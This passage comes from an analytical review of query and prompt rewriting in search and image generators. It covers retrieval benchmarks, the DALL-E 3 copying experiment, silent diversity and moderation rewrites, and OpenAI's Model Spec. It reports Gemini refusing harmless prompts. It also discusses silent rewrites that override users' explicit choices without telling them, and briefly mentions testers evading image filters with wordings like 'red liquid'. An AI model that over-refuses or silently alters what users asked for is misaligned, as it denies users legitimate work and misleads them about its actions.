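and takes a geometric mean when a rewrite swaps several words. A value above 1 means that the rewrite moved toward commoner words. On TREC-COVID, the mean was 1,153 for queries that improved and 2.7 for queries that got worse, but a few enormous values, such as the one for "COVID-19," account for most of the contrast. The medians were 2.54 and 1.99, and queries whose results did not change had the highest median of all, 2.81. The pattern on FiQA is more convincing, with a median of 1.68 for improved queries and 1.01 for worsened ones, and SciFact shows a similar gap.

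The wording of the instruction also mattered. Kotte tried two alternatives to the baseline instruction on FiQA and counted how often the score fell by any amount. The baseline harmed 35.3% of queries. A minimal instruction, which told the rewriter to keep all technical terms, names, numbers and acronyms and to add no constraints, harmed 23.6%. An aggressive one, which invited the rewriter to add context and expand abbreviations, harmed 42.4%. But average VOR fell further under the minimal instruction (by 0.025) than under the baseline (by 0.014), so lost overlap can explain only part of the harm.

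A second rewriter, GPT-4o-mini, lowered MPNet's score on FiQA by 7.7%, compared with 10.3% for Ministral, so the damage is not limited to one model. Both rewriters are small models. A stronger one might not have brought up e-commerce, but it would still lack information about which synonym the relevant document uses. Results from query expansion also suggest that better rewriters bring limited gains. In *Compute Allocation for Reasoning-Intensive Retrieval Agents* (2026), expansion by the cheapest of four Gemini 2.5 set-ups raised BM25's score from 0.145 to 0.289 on queries that require reasoning. The most expensive set-up cost 27 times as much per query and reached 0.300.

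### Why choosing query by query gained little

Rewriting only the queries that would benefit requires predicting which rewrites will do harm. Kotte trained a simple classifier to do this, using the change in VOR, the share of new words and the change in length. Its AUC on FiQA was 0.593, which is the probability that it gives a randomly chosen harmful rewrite a higher risk score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing would give 0.5. The classifier also had information that a search system would not have in normal use, because calculating the change in VOR requires knowing the relevant documents.

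At the chosen threshold, the classifier caught 86.5% of harmful rewrites, but only 38.9% of the rewrites it flagged were harmful. Since 35.3% of all rewrites were harmful, it must have flagged nearly four in five. Rejecting the flagged rewrites was therefore much like never rewriting, and scored 0.499 on FiQA, compared with 0.500 for leaving every query unchanged.

Averaged over the three collections, never rewriting scored 0.556, always rewriting scored 0.554, and the classifier scored 0.563, which is not a reliable improvement. Always picking the better version of each query would have scored 0.604. That is only 0.048 above never rewriting, partly because nearly half of the FiQA rewrites made no difference to the score, and the classifier achieved just 0.007 of that gain. Rewriting only the TREC-COVID queries scored 0.572, but that rule came from looking at the results.

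The near tie between always and never rewriting also depends on the averaging method. Kotte gives each collection equal weight, so the 50 TREC-COVID queries count as much as the 648 FiQA queries. If each query counts equally, never rewriting scores about 0.548 and always rewriting about 0.516.

Having more rewrites to choose from raises the best possible score but does not make choosing much easier. *Route Me If You Can* (Le, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) tested selectors that chose among the original query and ten rewrites of it. On web queries with BM25, the original scored 0.424, the best single method 0.559 and a perfect choice for each query 0.666. Some of the gap between the last two scores is luck, because the best of eleven results, picked in hindsight, will look good even if nobody could have predicted it. The best practical selector scored 0.588. It ran all eleven searches and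 had a language model grade the retrieved documents against the original query, which takes a lot of computation.

With the dense retriever BGE, the best single method scored 0.600 on the same queries, against 0.586 for the original queries, and no selector beat either score. The selectors did even worse with SPLADE on the more varied BEIR collections, scoring between 0.22 and 0.28, against 0.525 for leaving every query unchanged. At least with these retrievers, choosing one policy in advance would have worked better than using any of the selectors.

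### Stronger retrievers have more to lose

Weller, Lo and colleagues (2023), in *When do Generative Query and Document Expansions Fail?*, tested 24 retrieval models and found that expansion helped less the better a model performed without it, and generally harmed the strongest models. The exceptions were mostly on collections with very long queries. On FiQA, expanding the query raised the score of DPR, a weak retriever, from 0.144 to 0.191, but lowered MPNet's from 0.445 to 0.404. After reading examples of errors, Weller and colleagues suggest that the added words help retrieve more of the relevant documents but make it harder to distinguish the best documents from near misses.

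Rewriting also hurt a strong retriever and helped a weaker one on newer, harder tasks. *Benchmarking Information Retrieval Models on Complex Retrieval Tasks* (Killingback and Zamani, 2025) covers eight tasks, including finding a movie from a vague memory, a theorem that helps with a math problem and a clinical trial that suits a patient's history. Killingback and Zamani used a model to rewrite each query as an answer, an imaginary document or a long piece of reasoning. These rewrites lowered the average nDCG@10 of the best retriever, GTE Qwen 7B, from 0.346 to 0.302, 0.280 and 0.289 respectively. They raised BM25's average from 0.128 to 0.172, 0.195 and 0.180, still far below GTE Qwen 7B's score with the original queries.

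The effect of rewriting depends on the task as well as the retriever's strength. On the theorem task, searching with a generated answer raised BM25's score from 0.021 to 0.315, and even GTE Qwen 7B's rose from 0.374 to 0.427. A math problem shares few words with the theorem behind it, but a rewriter that recognizes the theorem can name it. On the movie task, the same method cut GTE Qwen 7B's score from 0.253 to 0.114, probably because the rewriter often guessed the wrong movie and the retriever then searched for that movie instead of the one the user had described.

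Bigdeli, Incesu and colleagues (2026), in *A Reproducibility Study of LLM-Based Query Reformulation*, compared ten methods under identical conditions and found that gains under keyword search (BM25) often shrank or reversed with dense and learned sparse retrievers. Many early successes may therefore reflect how BM25 works more than the value of rewriting.

In one substantial counterexample, *Generated Query Expansion Still Helps Strong Sparse Retrieval*, Barron, Trotter and colleagues (2026) added generated text to queries for SPLADE-v3, a strong retriever, on three scientific collections. All four kinds of text improved average performance on all three collections, and eleven of the twelve gains were statistically significant. The best gains ranged from 4.8% to 9.5%. Shuffling the words of the generated text made little difference, so the benefit came from the vocabulary rather than the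 word order.

Unlike in the other experiments, Barron and colleagues encoded the original query and the expansion separately, then mixed the two encodings in fixed proportions. Expansion helped in all 90 settings that gave the original query at least 30% of the weight, and all the failures occurred in settings that gave it 10% or 20%. This fits the Query2doc result, where the passage hurt retrieval when used alone but helped when combined with the query.

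Weller and colleagues reported little difference between putting an expansion before the query, putting it after, and replacing the query with it, which seems to be evidence to the contrary. But a generated passage is usually much longer than a query, so the user's words may have little influence even when they are kept. Expansion may also be unusually helpful on the scientific collections, because their users often don't know the papers' specialist terms.

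### Queries that depend on a conversation

The case for rewriting is strongest when the query makes no sense by itself. If a user types "Which of the aforementioned ones is natural, not pill-based?", no retriever could find useful documents from those words alone. A rewriter that has the conversation can replace "the aforementioned ones" with the products the assistant has just listed, adding information that the user supplied earlier. *uva-irlab-conv at SemEval-2026 Task 8* (2026), from the runner-up in a competition on multi-turn retrieval, describes such rewriting as a dominant approach in conversational question answering.

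In *Sifei at SemEval-2026 Task 8*, Meng and Ilvovsky (2026), who came third of 38 teams, measured how much query rewriting improved search. On 777 conversation turns, searching with the user's last message scored 0.351 on nDCG@5, which counts only the top five results. The organizers' rewrites raised this to 0.394, and GPT-5.2's rewrites to 0.414. Part of that gain comes from the conversation history, which only the rewriter received.

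Joining the last message to the rewrite raised the retrieval score by only 0.0006, a negligible amount. It helped slightly more with the answers a model then wrote, raising a combined quality measure from 0.581 to 0.592. Meng and Ilvovsky suggest that a rewrite used alone can bias the answer toward the rewriter's interpretation. They also report that turning the conversation into keyword lists or imaginary documents consistently hurt results by distorting the intent. The hardest queries tended to come after the fifth turn, when the rewriter has more history to sort through and the request may have changed, as a later section describes.

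Access to the conversation can also lead a rewriter to add too much. Zerhoudi, Kostric and Mitrović (2026), in *Faithful Query Resolution for Conversational Search*, give the example of a user who corrects the assistant with "I mean black garlic." The message already names its subject, but a rewriter may turn it into "how to use black garlic in gourmet cooking," adding a purpose the user never mentioned. They propose a rewriter that replaces only pronouns and other references to earlier turns.

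On an older set of conversations, this restrained rewriter scored 0.231 on nDCG@10, against 0.221 for a version that added more context and 0.153 for a small model trained to produce rewrites that retrieve well. Queries that people had resolved by hand scored 0.345, so even in this favorable case the rewriter fell well short of people. It also found fewer of the relevant passages than the version that added more context, with 44.8% in its first thousand results against 58.1%.

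Zerhoudi and colleagues recover part of that loss by running several searches and merging the lists. A passage's score is the sum of w ÷ (60 + rank) over the lists in which it appears, where w is 2 for the restrained query and 1 for the trained model's rewrites and the user's raw message. The share of relevant passages found rose to 51.9%, while nDCG@10 barely changed, at 0.228. The other queries could add passages that the restrained query had missed without dominating the ranking.

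In live runs with simulated users, this combination retrieved the best documents of the team's five systems, with an nDCG@5 of 0.534 against 0.507 for the next best. The system that used only the trained rewriter retrieved the worst documents but had a higher average satisfaction rating, 3.77 out of 5 against 3.61 for the combination. A language model assigned the ratings and the differences are small, so they may be noise, but they provide no evidence that better retrieval made these conversations more satisfying.

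## Silent rewriting in DALL-E 3: an experiment with 1,893 people

Most of the tests described so far score each rewrite once, without letting a user see the result and try again. People often use image generators by trial and error, changing a few words of the prompt after seeing each picture. A hidden rewriter complicates this because it may change other words at the same time.

OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 3 used a replacement design. GPT-4 read the user's prompt, usually added detail or restructured it, and passed only the rewrite to the image model. OpenAI meant the rewrites to improve the images, among other purposes covered in a later section. In *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2025) tested how well people could get the image they wanted with and without this step.

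### Copying a picture

In December 2023, the researchers recruited 2,059 people in the United States through Prolific, a site for paid research participants, and analyzed the results of the 1,893 who completed the task properly. Each person saw one of 15 target images and had 25 minutes to copy it by typing at least ten prompts. One target showed a blonde woman in a surgical mask and black gloves, holding a red shopping basket. The generator did not retain earlier attempts, so every prompt had to describe the whole picture. Participants earned $4, plus $8 if their best copy put them in the top fifth.

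The researchers randomly assigned each person to DALL-E 2, an older generator that used prompts as typed, or to one of two versions of DALL-E 3, one with GPT-4's rewriting left on and one with it partly suppressed. OpenAI offered no way to turn rewriting off, so the researchers suppressed it by starting each prompt with a hidden instruction that included the words "DO NOT add any detail; just use it AS IS." GPT-4 still changed 59% of these prompts. On a scale where 100 is an exact match, the text that reached the image model scored 77 for similarity to the user's prompt with suppression and 44 without it. Participants didn't know which generator they had or that anything might rewrite their prompts.

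The researchers chose the picture each participant tried to copy, so they could measure how close each result came to what the participant intended. In most studies of rewriting, researchers have to guess at the user's intent. Being attractive did not in itself raise a picture's score, which avoids the main problem with output ratings. However, GPT-4 saw only the participant's words, so it could not add any information about the target picture.

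To score the copies, the researchers used CLIP, a neural network trained on images and text together. CLIP converts a picture into an embedding, a vector like those that dense retrievers use for text, and gives similar pictures similar vectors. If a and b are the vectors for the target and the copy, their cosine similarity is

cos(a, b) = (a · b) ÷ (|a| |b|),

which is the cosine of the angle between them when one treats each vector as an arrow. Two arrows pointing the same way score 1, and two at right angles score 0. Since the same prompt produces a different picture each time, the researchers generated ten pictures per prompt and averaged their scores.

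| Group | People | Average similarity, compared with DALL-E 2 |
|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 2 | 655 | – |
| DALL-E 3, rewriting suppressed | 629 | +0.0164 |
| DALL-E 3, rewriting on | 609 | +0.0069 |

Rewriting therefore reduced the benefit of the newer generator from 0.0164 to 0.0069, a loss of 58%. Jahani and colleagues give a 95% interval of 40% to 76% for this loss. That looks narrow, because the 0.0069 is barely distinguishable from zero (p = 0.042). A rough calculation from the published figures, treating the three groups as independent and equally precise, gives about 25% to 90%. Both intervals indicate that rewriting reduced the benefit, but the size of the loss is less certain than the published interval suggests.

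The 58% is the reduction in the gain, although MIT Sloan's *Study*, an article about the experiment from MIT's business school, reports that rewriting degraded performance by 58%. Average similarity ranged from 0.669 on the hardest target to 0.892 on the easiest, so a loss of 0.0095 is between 1% and 1.5% of the score. The loss is also about 0.11 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, a prompt from the group with suppressed rewriting would beat one from the rewriting group, for the same target, about 53% of the time.

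When Jahani and colleagues adjusted the scores for how hard each target was, the rewriting group's average no longer differed significantly from the DALL-E 2 group's, though its best attempts were still better. The group with suppressed rewriting beat both others on every version of the measure, including DreamSim, an alternative to CLIP that agrees more closely with human judgments of similarity. The evidence that rewriting made the copies worse is therefore stronger than the evidence that DALL-E 3 with rewriting beat DALL-E 2.

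### Replaying old prompts on the new generator

People using DALL-E 3 without heavy rewriting had two advantages over people using DALL-E 2. Their generator was better, and they could learn what it was capable of and write prompts to suit it, which the researchers call prompt adaptation. Their prompts were 24% longer on average, and the gap grew over successive attempts. Nouns and adjectives made up about the same share of the text in both groups, so the extra words were not padding.

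To separate the two advantages, the researchers ran both groups' prompts on both generators a few months later, with rewriting suppressed on DALL-E 3. The table shows average similarity compared with DALL-E 2 users' prompts run on DALL-E 2.

| Who wrote the prompts | Run on DALL-E 2 | Run on DALL-E 3 |
|---|---|---|
| People using DALL-E 2 | 0 | +0.0084 |
| People using DALL-E 3 | +0.0020 | +0.0164 |

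Running the old prompts on the new generator added 0.0084, or 51% of the total gain. This is the model effect, because the prompts stayed the same. The prompting effect, from replacing those prompts with ones written by DALL-E 3 users, added 0.0079, or 48%. The researchers estimated the two effects separately, so they do not add up exactly to the total. The prompting effect is less certain, with a p-value of 0.024.

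The even split depends on the order of the steps. Changing the prompts first, while keeping DALL-E 2, yields a gain of only 0.0020, which is indistinguishable from zero. Changing the generator then adds 0.0144, so the prompts would account for 12% of the total gain and the generator for 88%. Both orders are valid. The table shows that the adapted prompts helped little until people had a generator that could follow them, which is what the researchers mean when they call adaptation a complement to the model.

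The mathematical model they offer explains this less well. It sets the quality of a picture at

Q = 1 − e^(−θsx),

where θ is the generator's capacity, s is the user's skill and x is the effort put into prompts. If each unit of effort costs k, the best amount is x* = ln(θs/k) ÷ (θs). The 2025 version states that a more capable generator encourages more effort. But when effort is cheap, as the researchers assume, the formula gives the opposite result. With k = 0.01, doubling θs from 0.5 to 1 lowers the best effort from 7.8 to 4.6, because the better generator needs less help. Real participants wrote more, so the evidence for adaptation comes from the replay and not from this model.

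Prompts written for DALL-E 2 gained 0.0084 when the researchers replayed them on DALL-E 3, although the people who wrote them had never used the newer model. The rewriting group, who spent up to 25 minutes working with DALL-E 3 and its rewriter, gained 0.0069. The difference is well within the margin of error, but it suggests that rewriting cancelled out about as much as people would have gained by adapting to the model.

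People seem to have adapted to DALL-E 3 even when their prompts were rewritten. Prompts in the rewriting group were about as long as those in the group with suppressed rewriting, and significantly longer than those written for DALL-E 2. People apparently noticed that the new generator could use more detail and supplied it, but GPT-4 may then have diluted or altered that detail before the image model received it.

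The researchers did not test the rewriting group's original prompts with rewriting turned off. If the resulting images were as close to the targets as the other DALL-E 3 group's, that would mean the two groups had learned to write prompts equally well and the rewriter had made good prompts worse. If the images were less close, that would mean using the rewriter had also led people to write worse prompts.

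### What hidden rewriting does to trial and error

Suppose a participant recreating the picture of the woman with the shopping basket gets white gloves and adds the word "black" to the prompt. The rewriter keeps the word but also inserts a supermarket aisle and warm evening light. The gloves are now right, but the picture as a whole looks less like the target. The participant can't see the rewrite, so they may blame their own change and undo it, or try to remove the aisle by rewording a part of the prompt that didn't cause it.

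People respond to changes they did not cause. For each prompt, Jahani and colleagues compared the picture the participant had seen with other pictures generated from the same prompt. When chance had produced an unusually good one, the participant's next prompt tended to be longer and more like the previous prompt, often containing it word for word. Participants could not tell whether a good picture came from luck or from a well-written prompt. A hidden rewriter adds another source of variation they did not cause, so it could plausibly mislead them too.

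The measurements don't show that rewriting slowed people's learning. On the first attempt, before anyone had learned anything from a picture, the rewriting group was already behind the DALL-E 3 group whose rewriting was suppressed. All three groups improved with practice. The group with suppressed rewriting extended its lead over the DALL-E 2 group, but the researchers found no consistent evidence that it improved faster than the rewriting group. This pattern suggests that the rewriter made each prompt somewhat worse from the start. A modest effect on learning could still have gone undetected, since people made only ten attempts and their scores varied a lot.

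The explanation of why the rewrites made the copies worse is also an inference. After reading the rewrites, Jahani and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 often added "extraneous details" or subtly changed the meaning. They did not report how often each problem occurred, or check whether the prompts GPT-4 changed most produced the worst copies. Their explanation is probably right, because GPT-4 could not see the target and the details it invented would usually be wrong, but the experiment measured only the drop in similarity.

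The rewriter's problem seems to have been missing information more than poor writing. The researchers also had GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images, write prompts for the same targets. On the easiest target, its prompts averaged 0.944, against 0.892 for the participants. The comparison is rough, but a model closely related to the rewriter apparently wrote very good prompts when given the target image.

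GPT-4 still changed most prompts in the suppressed group, so the experiment compared heavy rewriting with lighter rewriting. It therefore probably understates the harm. If rewriting makes the copies worse, a group with no rewriting should have done even better.

Copying an image, however, is an unusually harsh test of a rewriter, because any detail it adds that isn't in the target is a mistake. A person who asks for "a cozy kitchen" may be happy with many different kitchens. OpenAI has since retired DALL-E 3, and developers now train rewriters specifically for image generators, so the 58% figure does not describe current products. How a rewriter affects users who know exactly what they want is still an open question.

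### A task with no single right picture

In the summer of 2025, the researchers repeated the experiment with a looser goal. They had 1,857 people design a logo from a short brief. One brief asked for a logo with a pine tree, hops and barley for Green Pine Brewery, a family-owned business in Vermont, to use on beer labels and merchandise. The three groups, the interface, the time limit and the pay were the same as before. The journal version, *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (2026), combines both experiments, for a total of 3,750 people and nearly 37,000 prompts.

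With no target to compare against, the researchers had GPT-4.1 nano, a small language model, look at two logos at a time and choose the one that better met the brief. It made nearly 21 million such choices. A standard method called the Bradley–Terry model then gave each logo a strength β, chosen so that the strengths fit the results as well as possible. In its usual form, the probability that logo i beats logo j is

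P(i beats j) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(βᵢ − βⱼ))).

Two equally strong logos each win half the time, and a logo that is stronger by 0.81 wins about 69% of the time.

| | Copying a picture | Designing a logo |
|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 3's gain, rewriting suppressed | 0.0164 | 0.8075 |
| The same gain in standard deviations | 0.19 | 0.57 |
| DALL-E 3's gain, rewriting on | 0.0069 | 0.8337 |
| Change in the gain from rewriting | −58% | +3.2% |
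| Published 95% interval for that change | −76% to −40% | −5.6% to +12.1% |
| Share of gain from the better generator | 51% | 92.7% |
| Share of gain from adapted prompts | 48% | 7.2% |

According to the abstract, rewriting can "modestly improve performance" when it is aligned with the task, but the logo result doesn't establish this because the 3.2% improvement is not statistically significant (p = 0.44). By the formula above, the extra 0.0262 in strength means a logo made with rewriting would beat one made without it about 50.7% of the time. A large loss is unlikely, since the bottom of the interval, −5.6%, is a loss of about 0.03 standard deviations, compared with a loss of 0.11 from rewriting in the copying task.

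In this experiment too, people adapted to DALL-E 3 by writing prompts almost 25% longer than those of DALL-E 2 users, but the added detail hardly improved the logos. This may be why rewriting did so little harm. If a user's careful wording adds almost nothing to the score, a rewriter can change it without lowering the score much.

Jahani and colleagues attribute the contrast to alignment. A rewriter that embellishes works against someone copying a picture, but it may suit someone who wants an appealing logo. This explanation is reasonable, though they did not vary alignment directly. They used one kind of rewriting on two tasks that also differed in year, scoring method and number of pictures per prompt. A cleaner test would keep the copying task and change only the rewriter's instructions, for example by telling one version to embellish and another to add nothing the user did not mention.

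The logo scores also don't show whether participants got the logos they wanted, because the judge knew only the brief. One brief was for a logo with a surfboard and an ocean wave, for an app that connects surfers. A participant asked for a light orange board on a light teal wave, with two people holding surfboards on the shore. If the rewriter had removed the two people and made the wave dark blue, the participant might have been annoyed, but the judge might have preferred the result. In the copying task, the same kind of change would have lowered the score.

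Human judges might not have settled the matter either, because the people who compared about 19,000 pairs of logos for the researchers often disagreed. On Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect and 0 is the level expected by chance, many briefs scored below 0.6 and several scored near zero or lower. The researchers therefore relied on the language model's choices as a reasonable proxy. Participants did not rate how well the logos matched what they had in mind, so the experiment can't show whether rewriting gave them the logo they wanted or only one that met the brief equally well.

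## Rewrites that serve the operator: moderation and diversity

Besides adding detail, DALL-E 3's rewriter applied company policy. For example, it removed the names of famous people and varied the race and gender of people whose appearance the user had not described. The operator, the company that runs a service, may have good reasons for such changes, but the user did not ask for them.

OpenAI announced an early measure of this kind for DALL-E 2 in July 2022. *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* described a technique that took effect when a prompt mentioned a person without specifying race or gender, such as "firefighter." In an internal evaluation, users were 12 times more likely to say that the images included people of diverse backgrounds after the change. If that is a ratio of percentages, at most about 8% of users can have said so before it. OpenAI did not report the sample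 size or whether the new images were closer to what people had wanted.

OpenAI did not explain how the technique worked. Some users suspected that it simply added words to their prompts. One of them, Woolf, told NBC News for *No quick fix* that the rumored method inserted terms such as "male," "female," "Black" or "Asian" at random. Unrequested text in some of the pictures was indirect evidence for this. In a press report archived by the AI Incident Database, Jamie Simon of the University of California, Berkeley, said that generated images rarely contain coherent text unless it is in the prompt. Stray lettering would therefore be expected if the generator had received a word that the user never typed. But OpenAI's announcement did not mention added words, so this remains a plausible inference for DALL-E 2.

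### What DALL-E 3's rewriter added and removed

OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), a report on the image generator's risks and safeguards, lists three policy tasks for the prompt rewriter: removing public figures' names, describing branded objects in generic terms, and giving people specific attributes. In an early trial, the people in the images were mostly white, young and female, so OpenAI tuned the rewriter to describe more varied people when a prompt didn't specify their attributes.

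Removing names discards something the user did choose. The rewrites replaced Kim Jong-un with "a political leader" in a request for him playing a ukulele on a beach in Hawaii, and LeBron James with "a professional basketball player" in a request for him as a jockey. In the early version, these rewrites were also unreliable, because the generator sometimes drew the famous person anyway.

OpenAI therefore added refusals, a longer list of blocked names and a check on finished images. It tested the result on 500 prompts from the trial that were likely to produce public figures. ChatGPT refused 33.8% of them, the image system blocked another 29.0%, and 0.7% still produced a public figure. The remaining 36.5% returned a picture without one. Some of those users probably never wanted a public figure, since many of the prompts did not explicitly ask for one. Others may have wanted one and received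 a stranger instead, without a refusal message, but OpenAI did not report how many.

OpenAI acknowledged that rewrites could change a prompt's meaning, introduce biases and conflict with users' preferences. In one example, a rewrite of a scene about tiny potato kings placed a middle-aged Filipino man and a young white woman with freckles among the potato citizens. Even an attribute added to an appropriate person can change other parts of the image. When OpenAI added "Japanese" to a description of an elderly man reading a newspaper in a park, the blurred background changed along with the man. In another test, describing a guitarist as Asian also made the violinist next to him look Asian, while describing him as African had no such effect on her.

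OpenAI also scored several setups on how well they followed its guidelines for varied prompts. Tuning the rewriter's instructions raised the score from 60.8 to 64.0, and a second rewriting pass by GPT-4 raised it to 75.3. OpenAI launched without the second pass because of the delay and complexity it would have added. The scores are meaningful only relative to each other, and they measure agreement with OpenAI's idea of a good rewrite, which may differ from the user's.

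### What users could see and switch off

Microsoft sold access to DALL-E 3 through its Azure cloud service, with a prompt rewriter that developers could not turn off or customize. According to Microsoft's *Prompt transformation*, the goal was "more diverse and higher-quality images while maintaining intent." The rewriter also added safety guidance to reduce requests for public figures, copyrighted or trademarked characters, and sexual, hateful or violent content.

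Developers could still read the prompt that the image model received, because each response included it in a field called revised_prompt. In Microsoft's example, the six-word request "Watercolor painting of the Seattle skyline" became 86 words, with a setting sun, the Space Needle, parks, Puget Sound and a snow-covered Mount Rainier. Nothing in that rewrite looks like moderation. But when a rewrite did contain a policy change, the developer had to guess which words came from policy and which were decoration, because the field showed only the final text. People using a developer's app saw the field only if the developer chose to display it.

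In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *API Image Generation in Dall-E-3 changes my original prompt without my permission*, one user reported asking for OpenAI's logo on a green background. The rewriter replaced the logo with an emblem depicting "the concept of openness and artificial intelligence," and the user got a green coin with a dollar sign. The rule about branded objects probably caused this, but the user couldn't tell that from the rewrite.

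The user who started the thread had asked for a painting of a sunflower with bees and found the result too busy. Adding "Do not revise my prompt" had no effect. An OpenAI employee then suggested telling the system "I NEED to test how the tool works with extremely simple prompts" and instructing it to add no detail. In effect, people had to invent a reason for wanting the system to use their own words. This worked for the sunflower, but others in the thread tried different wordings with mixed results. The experiment on copying pictures used much the same wording as the employee's to suppress rewriting.

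### Gemini's images of people

The best-known failure of a diversity measure came from Google, which in February 2024 suspended its chatbot Gemini's ability to generate pictures of people, three weeks after adding it. Gizmodo's *Google says it got it wrong over its AI imagery* (2024) describes public anger over images of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and over Gemini's apparent refusal to generate images of white people.

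In Google's explanation, *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, senior vice president Raghavan (2024) admitted two faults. Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people, but the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range." Gemini had also become much more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless prompts. Raghavan said Google had not wanted it to refuse to depict any particular group.

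This statement does not show that Gemini rewrote anyone's prompt. "Tuning" could mean further training, a standing instruction to the chatbot or extra words in each prompt, and any of these could have produced the same pictures. The suspicions NBC News reported were about DALL-E 2 and OpenAI's confirmation was about DALL-E 3, so neither is evidence of how Google's system worked.

A rewriter could easily make the same mistake. The 2022 rule for DALL-E 2 applied when a prompt didn't specify race or gender. A request for "a German soldier in 1943" doesn't specify race either, but few people who type it would consider the soldier's race an open choice, because the historical setting implies most of the answer. A rule that checks only for missing words can't distinguish a choice the user left open from one the user thought too obvious to mention.

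### When the user left the choice open

The argument for diversity rewriting is strongest when the prompt really does leave a person's appearance open, because leaving the prompt alone isn't neutral. If someone types "a veterinarian" and gets a young white woman, her age, race and gender come from patterns in the generator's training data rather than from the user's request. Rewriting the prompt can produce a more balanced set of pictures.

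Whether this helps the individual user depends partly on how many pictures they get. Suppose 80% of people who type "a veterinarian" imagine a woman and 20% imagine a man, and the generator shows a woman 95% of the time. A rewriter could instead specify a woman in 80% of pictures and a man in 20%. The table shows how often users would get at least one picture that matches what they imagined, if each picture is generated independently.

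| Pictures per request | Generator's default | With the rewriter |
|---|---|---|
| One | 77% | 68% |
| Four | 84% | 92% |

When the generator returns four pictures, nearly everyone who wanted a woman still gets at least one, and far more of those who wanted a man get one too. When it returns only one, the rewriter makes a mismatch more likely overall, although it helps the minority who wanted a man. An operator might still prefer to use the rewriter, because millions of pictures that repeat one stereotype can affect people who never used the generator. Reducing that effect is a legitimate aim, but it is different from giving the user what they wanted.

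The case for moderation is different because it applies even when the user's choice is clear. OpenAI notes in the system card that images based on popular culture may infringe copyrights or trademarks, and that realistic pictures of public figures can mislead people and raise questions of consent. In the 2025 edition of its Model Spec, OpenAI also lists protecting itself from "legal and reputational harm" among its goals. These are good reasons not to draw Kim Jong-un with a ukulele, but they don't justify drawing someone else without telling the user.

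Silent changes are also hard to notice. A user who asks for one firefighter can't tell from one picture whether a rule influenced it, and OpenAI itself analyzed data from a trial with more than 100,000 requests to find the original skew. Combining policy and embellishment in one rewrite makes this worse. In the forum thread, the sunflower user accepted rewriting for safety but objected to the added complexity, and couldn't refuse one without the other. The experiment in which rewriting removed 58% of DALL-E 3's advantage measured only the combined effect of the two.

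### Silent changes, disclosed changes and refusals

An operator that won't depict real people has at least three ways to handle the request for LeBron James as a jockey.

| Approach | What the user gets | What the user learns |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrite silently | A picture of some other basketball player as a jockey | Nothing. The generator may simply seem bad at faces |
| Rewrite and disclose | The same picture, with a note that the service removed the name | The name caused the change, and the rest of the request still works |
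| Refuse and explain | No picture | The service doesn't depict real people, so rewording won't help |

Refusing seems the better choice when the forbidden part is the point of the request. A picture of an anonymous basketball player is of little use to someone making a birthday card for a LeBron James fan, and a clear refusal saves them several attempts. If the forbidden part is incidental, such as a branded coffee cup on a desk, a disclosed substitution is more helpful. OpenAI has used both approaches for artists. The system card describes refusing requests for images in the style of a living artist. The Decoder's *DALL-E 3's system prompt reveals OpenAI's rules for generative image AI* describes an unofficial copy of the rewriter's instructions, which allowed the rewriter to replace the names of artists from the past 100 years with adjectives for their style.

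The drawback of explanations is that they show people who want to evade a rule exactly which words triggered it. OpenAI's testers found that asking for "red liquid" could get around restrictions on blood, and that hints could produce images of a public figure without the name. But a determined user can learn which words to avoid by trial and error, while without an explanation an ordinary user may never work out what went wrong. Refusals can also go too far, as Gemini's did with harmless prompts, but the user can see a refusal and complain about it.

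When a prompt is rewritten for diversity, there is no reason to refuse the request, since a firefighter is an acceptable subject. A short note would be enough: "You didn't say who the firefighter should be, so these pictures show a range of people." A user with someone particular in mind could then correct the result in one message.

### Disclosure and the Model Spec in 2026

Microsoft retired DALL-E 3 in March 2026 and directs customers to OpenAI's newer gpt-image models. According to Microsoft's documentation, prompt transformation isn't available for a model that does not return the revised_prompt field. OpenAI (2026) released GPT-Image-2.6 Sunburst and Flare on November 4. The announcement in its developer changelog covered features such as adjustable complexity and animated images but did not mention rewriting, so it is unclear from the announcement whether these models rewrite prompts.

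OpenAI's general policy is clearer. The company revised its Model Spec on October 29, 2026, and made faithfulness to human intent its foundation. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the outer boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within both. The new text, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), warns that a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" undermines human agency. It also warns against following instructions only literally.

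According to Cornelißen's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a model must never let preferences it infers from context override explicit instructions of equal or higher rank, and it should state its assumption or ask when something is unclear or sensitive. The first rule protects a user who asks for "a white veterinarian" from a model's guess that they would like variety. It gives less protection against a diversity rule written by OpenAI or a developer, because such a rule is a higher-ranking instruction, not a guess about the user. The user who asked for a German soldier in 1943 never mentioned race, so that request depends on the broader principle of following the spirit of an instruction.

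The Spec therefore gives users a stronger claim to know about an operator's changes than to prevent them. Another of its five values is honesty about what the model does, which is hard to reconcile with a silent substitution. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says the company doesn't want models to choose which instructions to obey based on its view of what is good for society, because OpenAI would then be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level." A hidden diversity rule comes close to that when it overrides a choice the user made. But the Spec describes intended behavior, and *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec.

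## Trained prompt rewriters for image generators

Image systems have kept their rewriters since DALL-E 3 mainly because generators draw what a prompt states more reliably than what it implies, not for policy reasons. Most people would expect bare branches from the prompt "a cherry tree in winter," but the prompt doesn't mention them, and a generator that has learned to link cherry trees with blossom may draw one in full flower. *Rewriting Without a Rewriter* (Abdulrahman, Poupart and Kothawade, 2026) tested plain prompts of this kind on SD3.5-Medium, an open image generator, and the generator's mistakes included spring blossoms.

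A language model can write missing facts into the prompt, such as that cherry trees lose their leaves. The researchers' rewriter, Qwen3-VL-32B, expanded the five-word prompt to 41 words, specifying bare branches, no blossoms, light snow, a quiet snowy landscape and "possibly" a gray sky.

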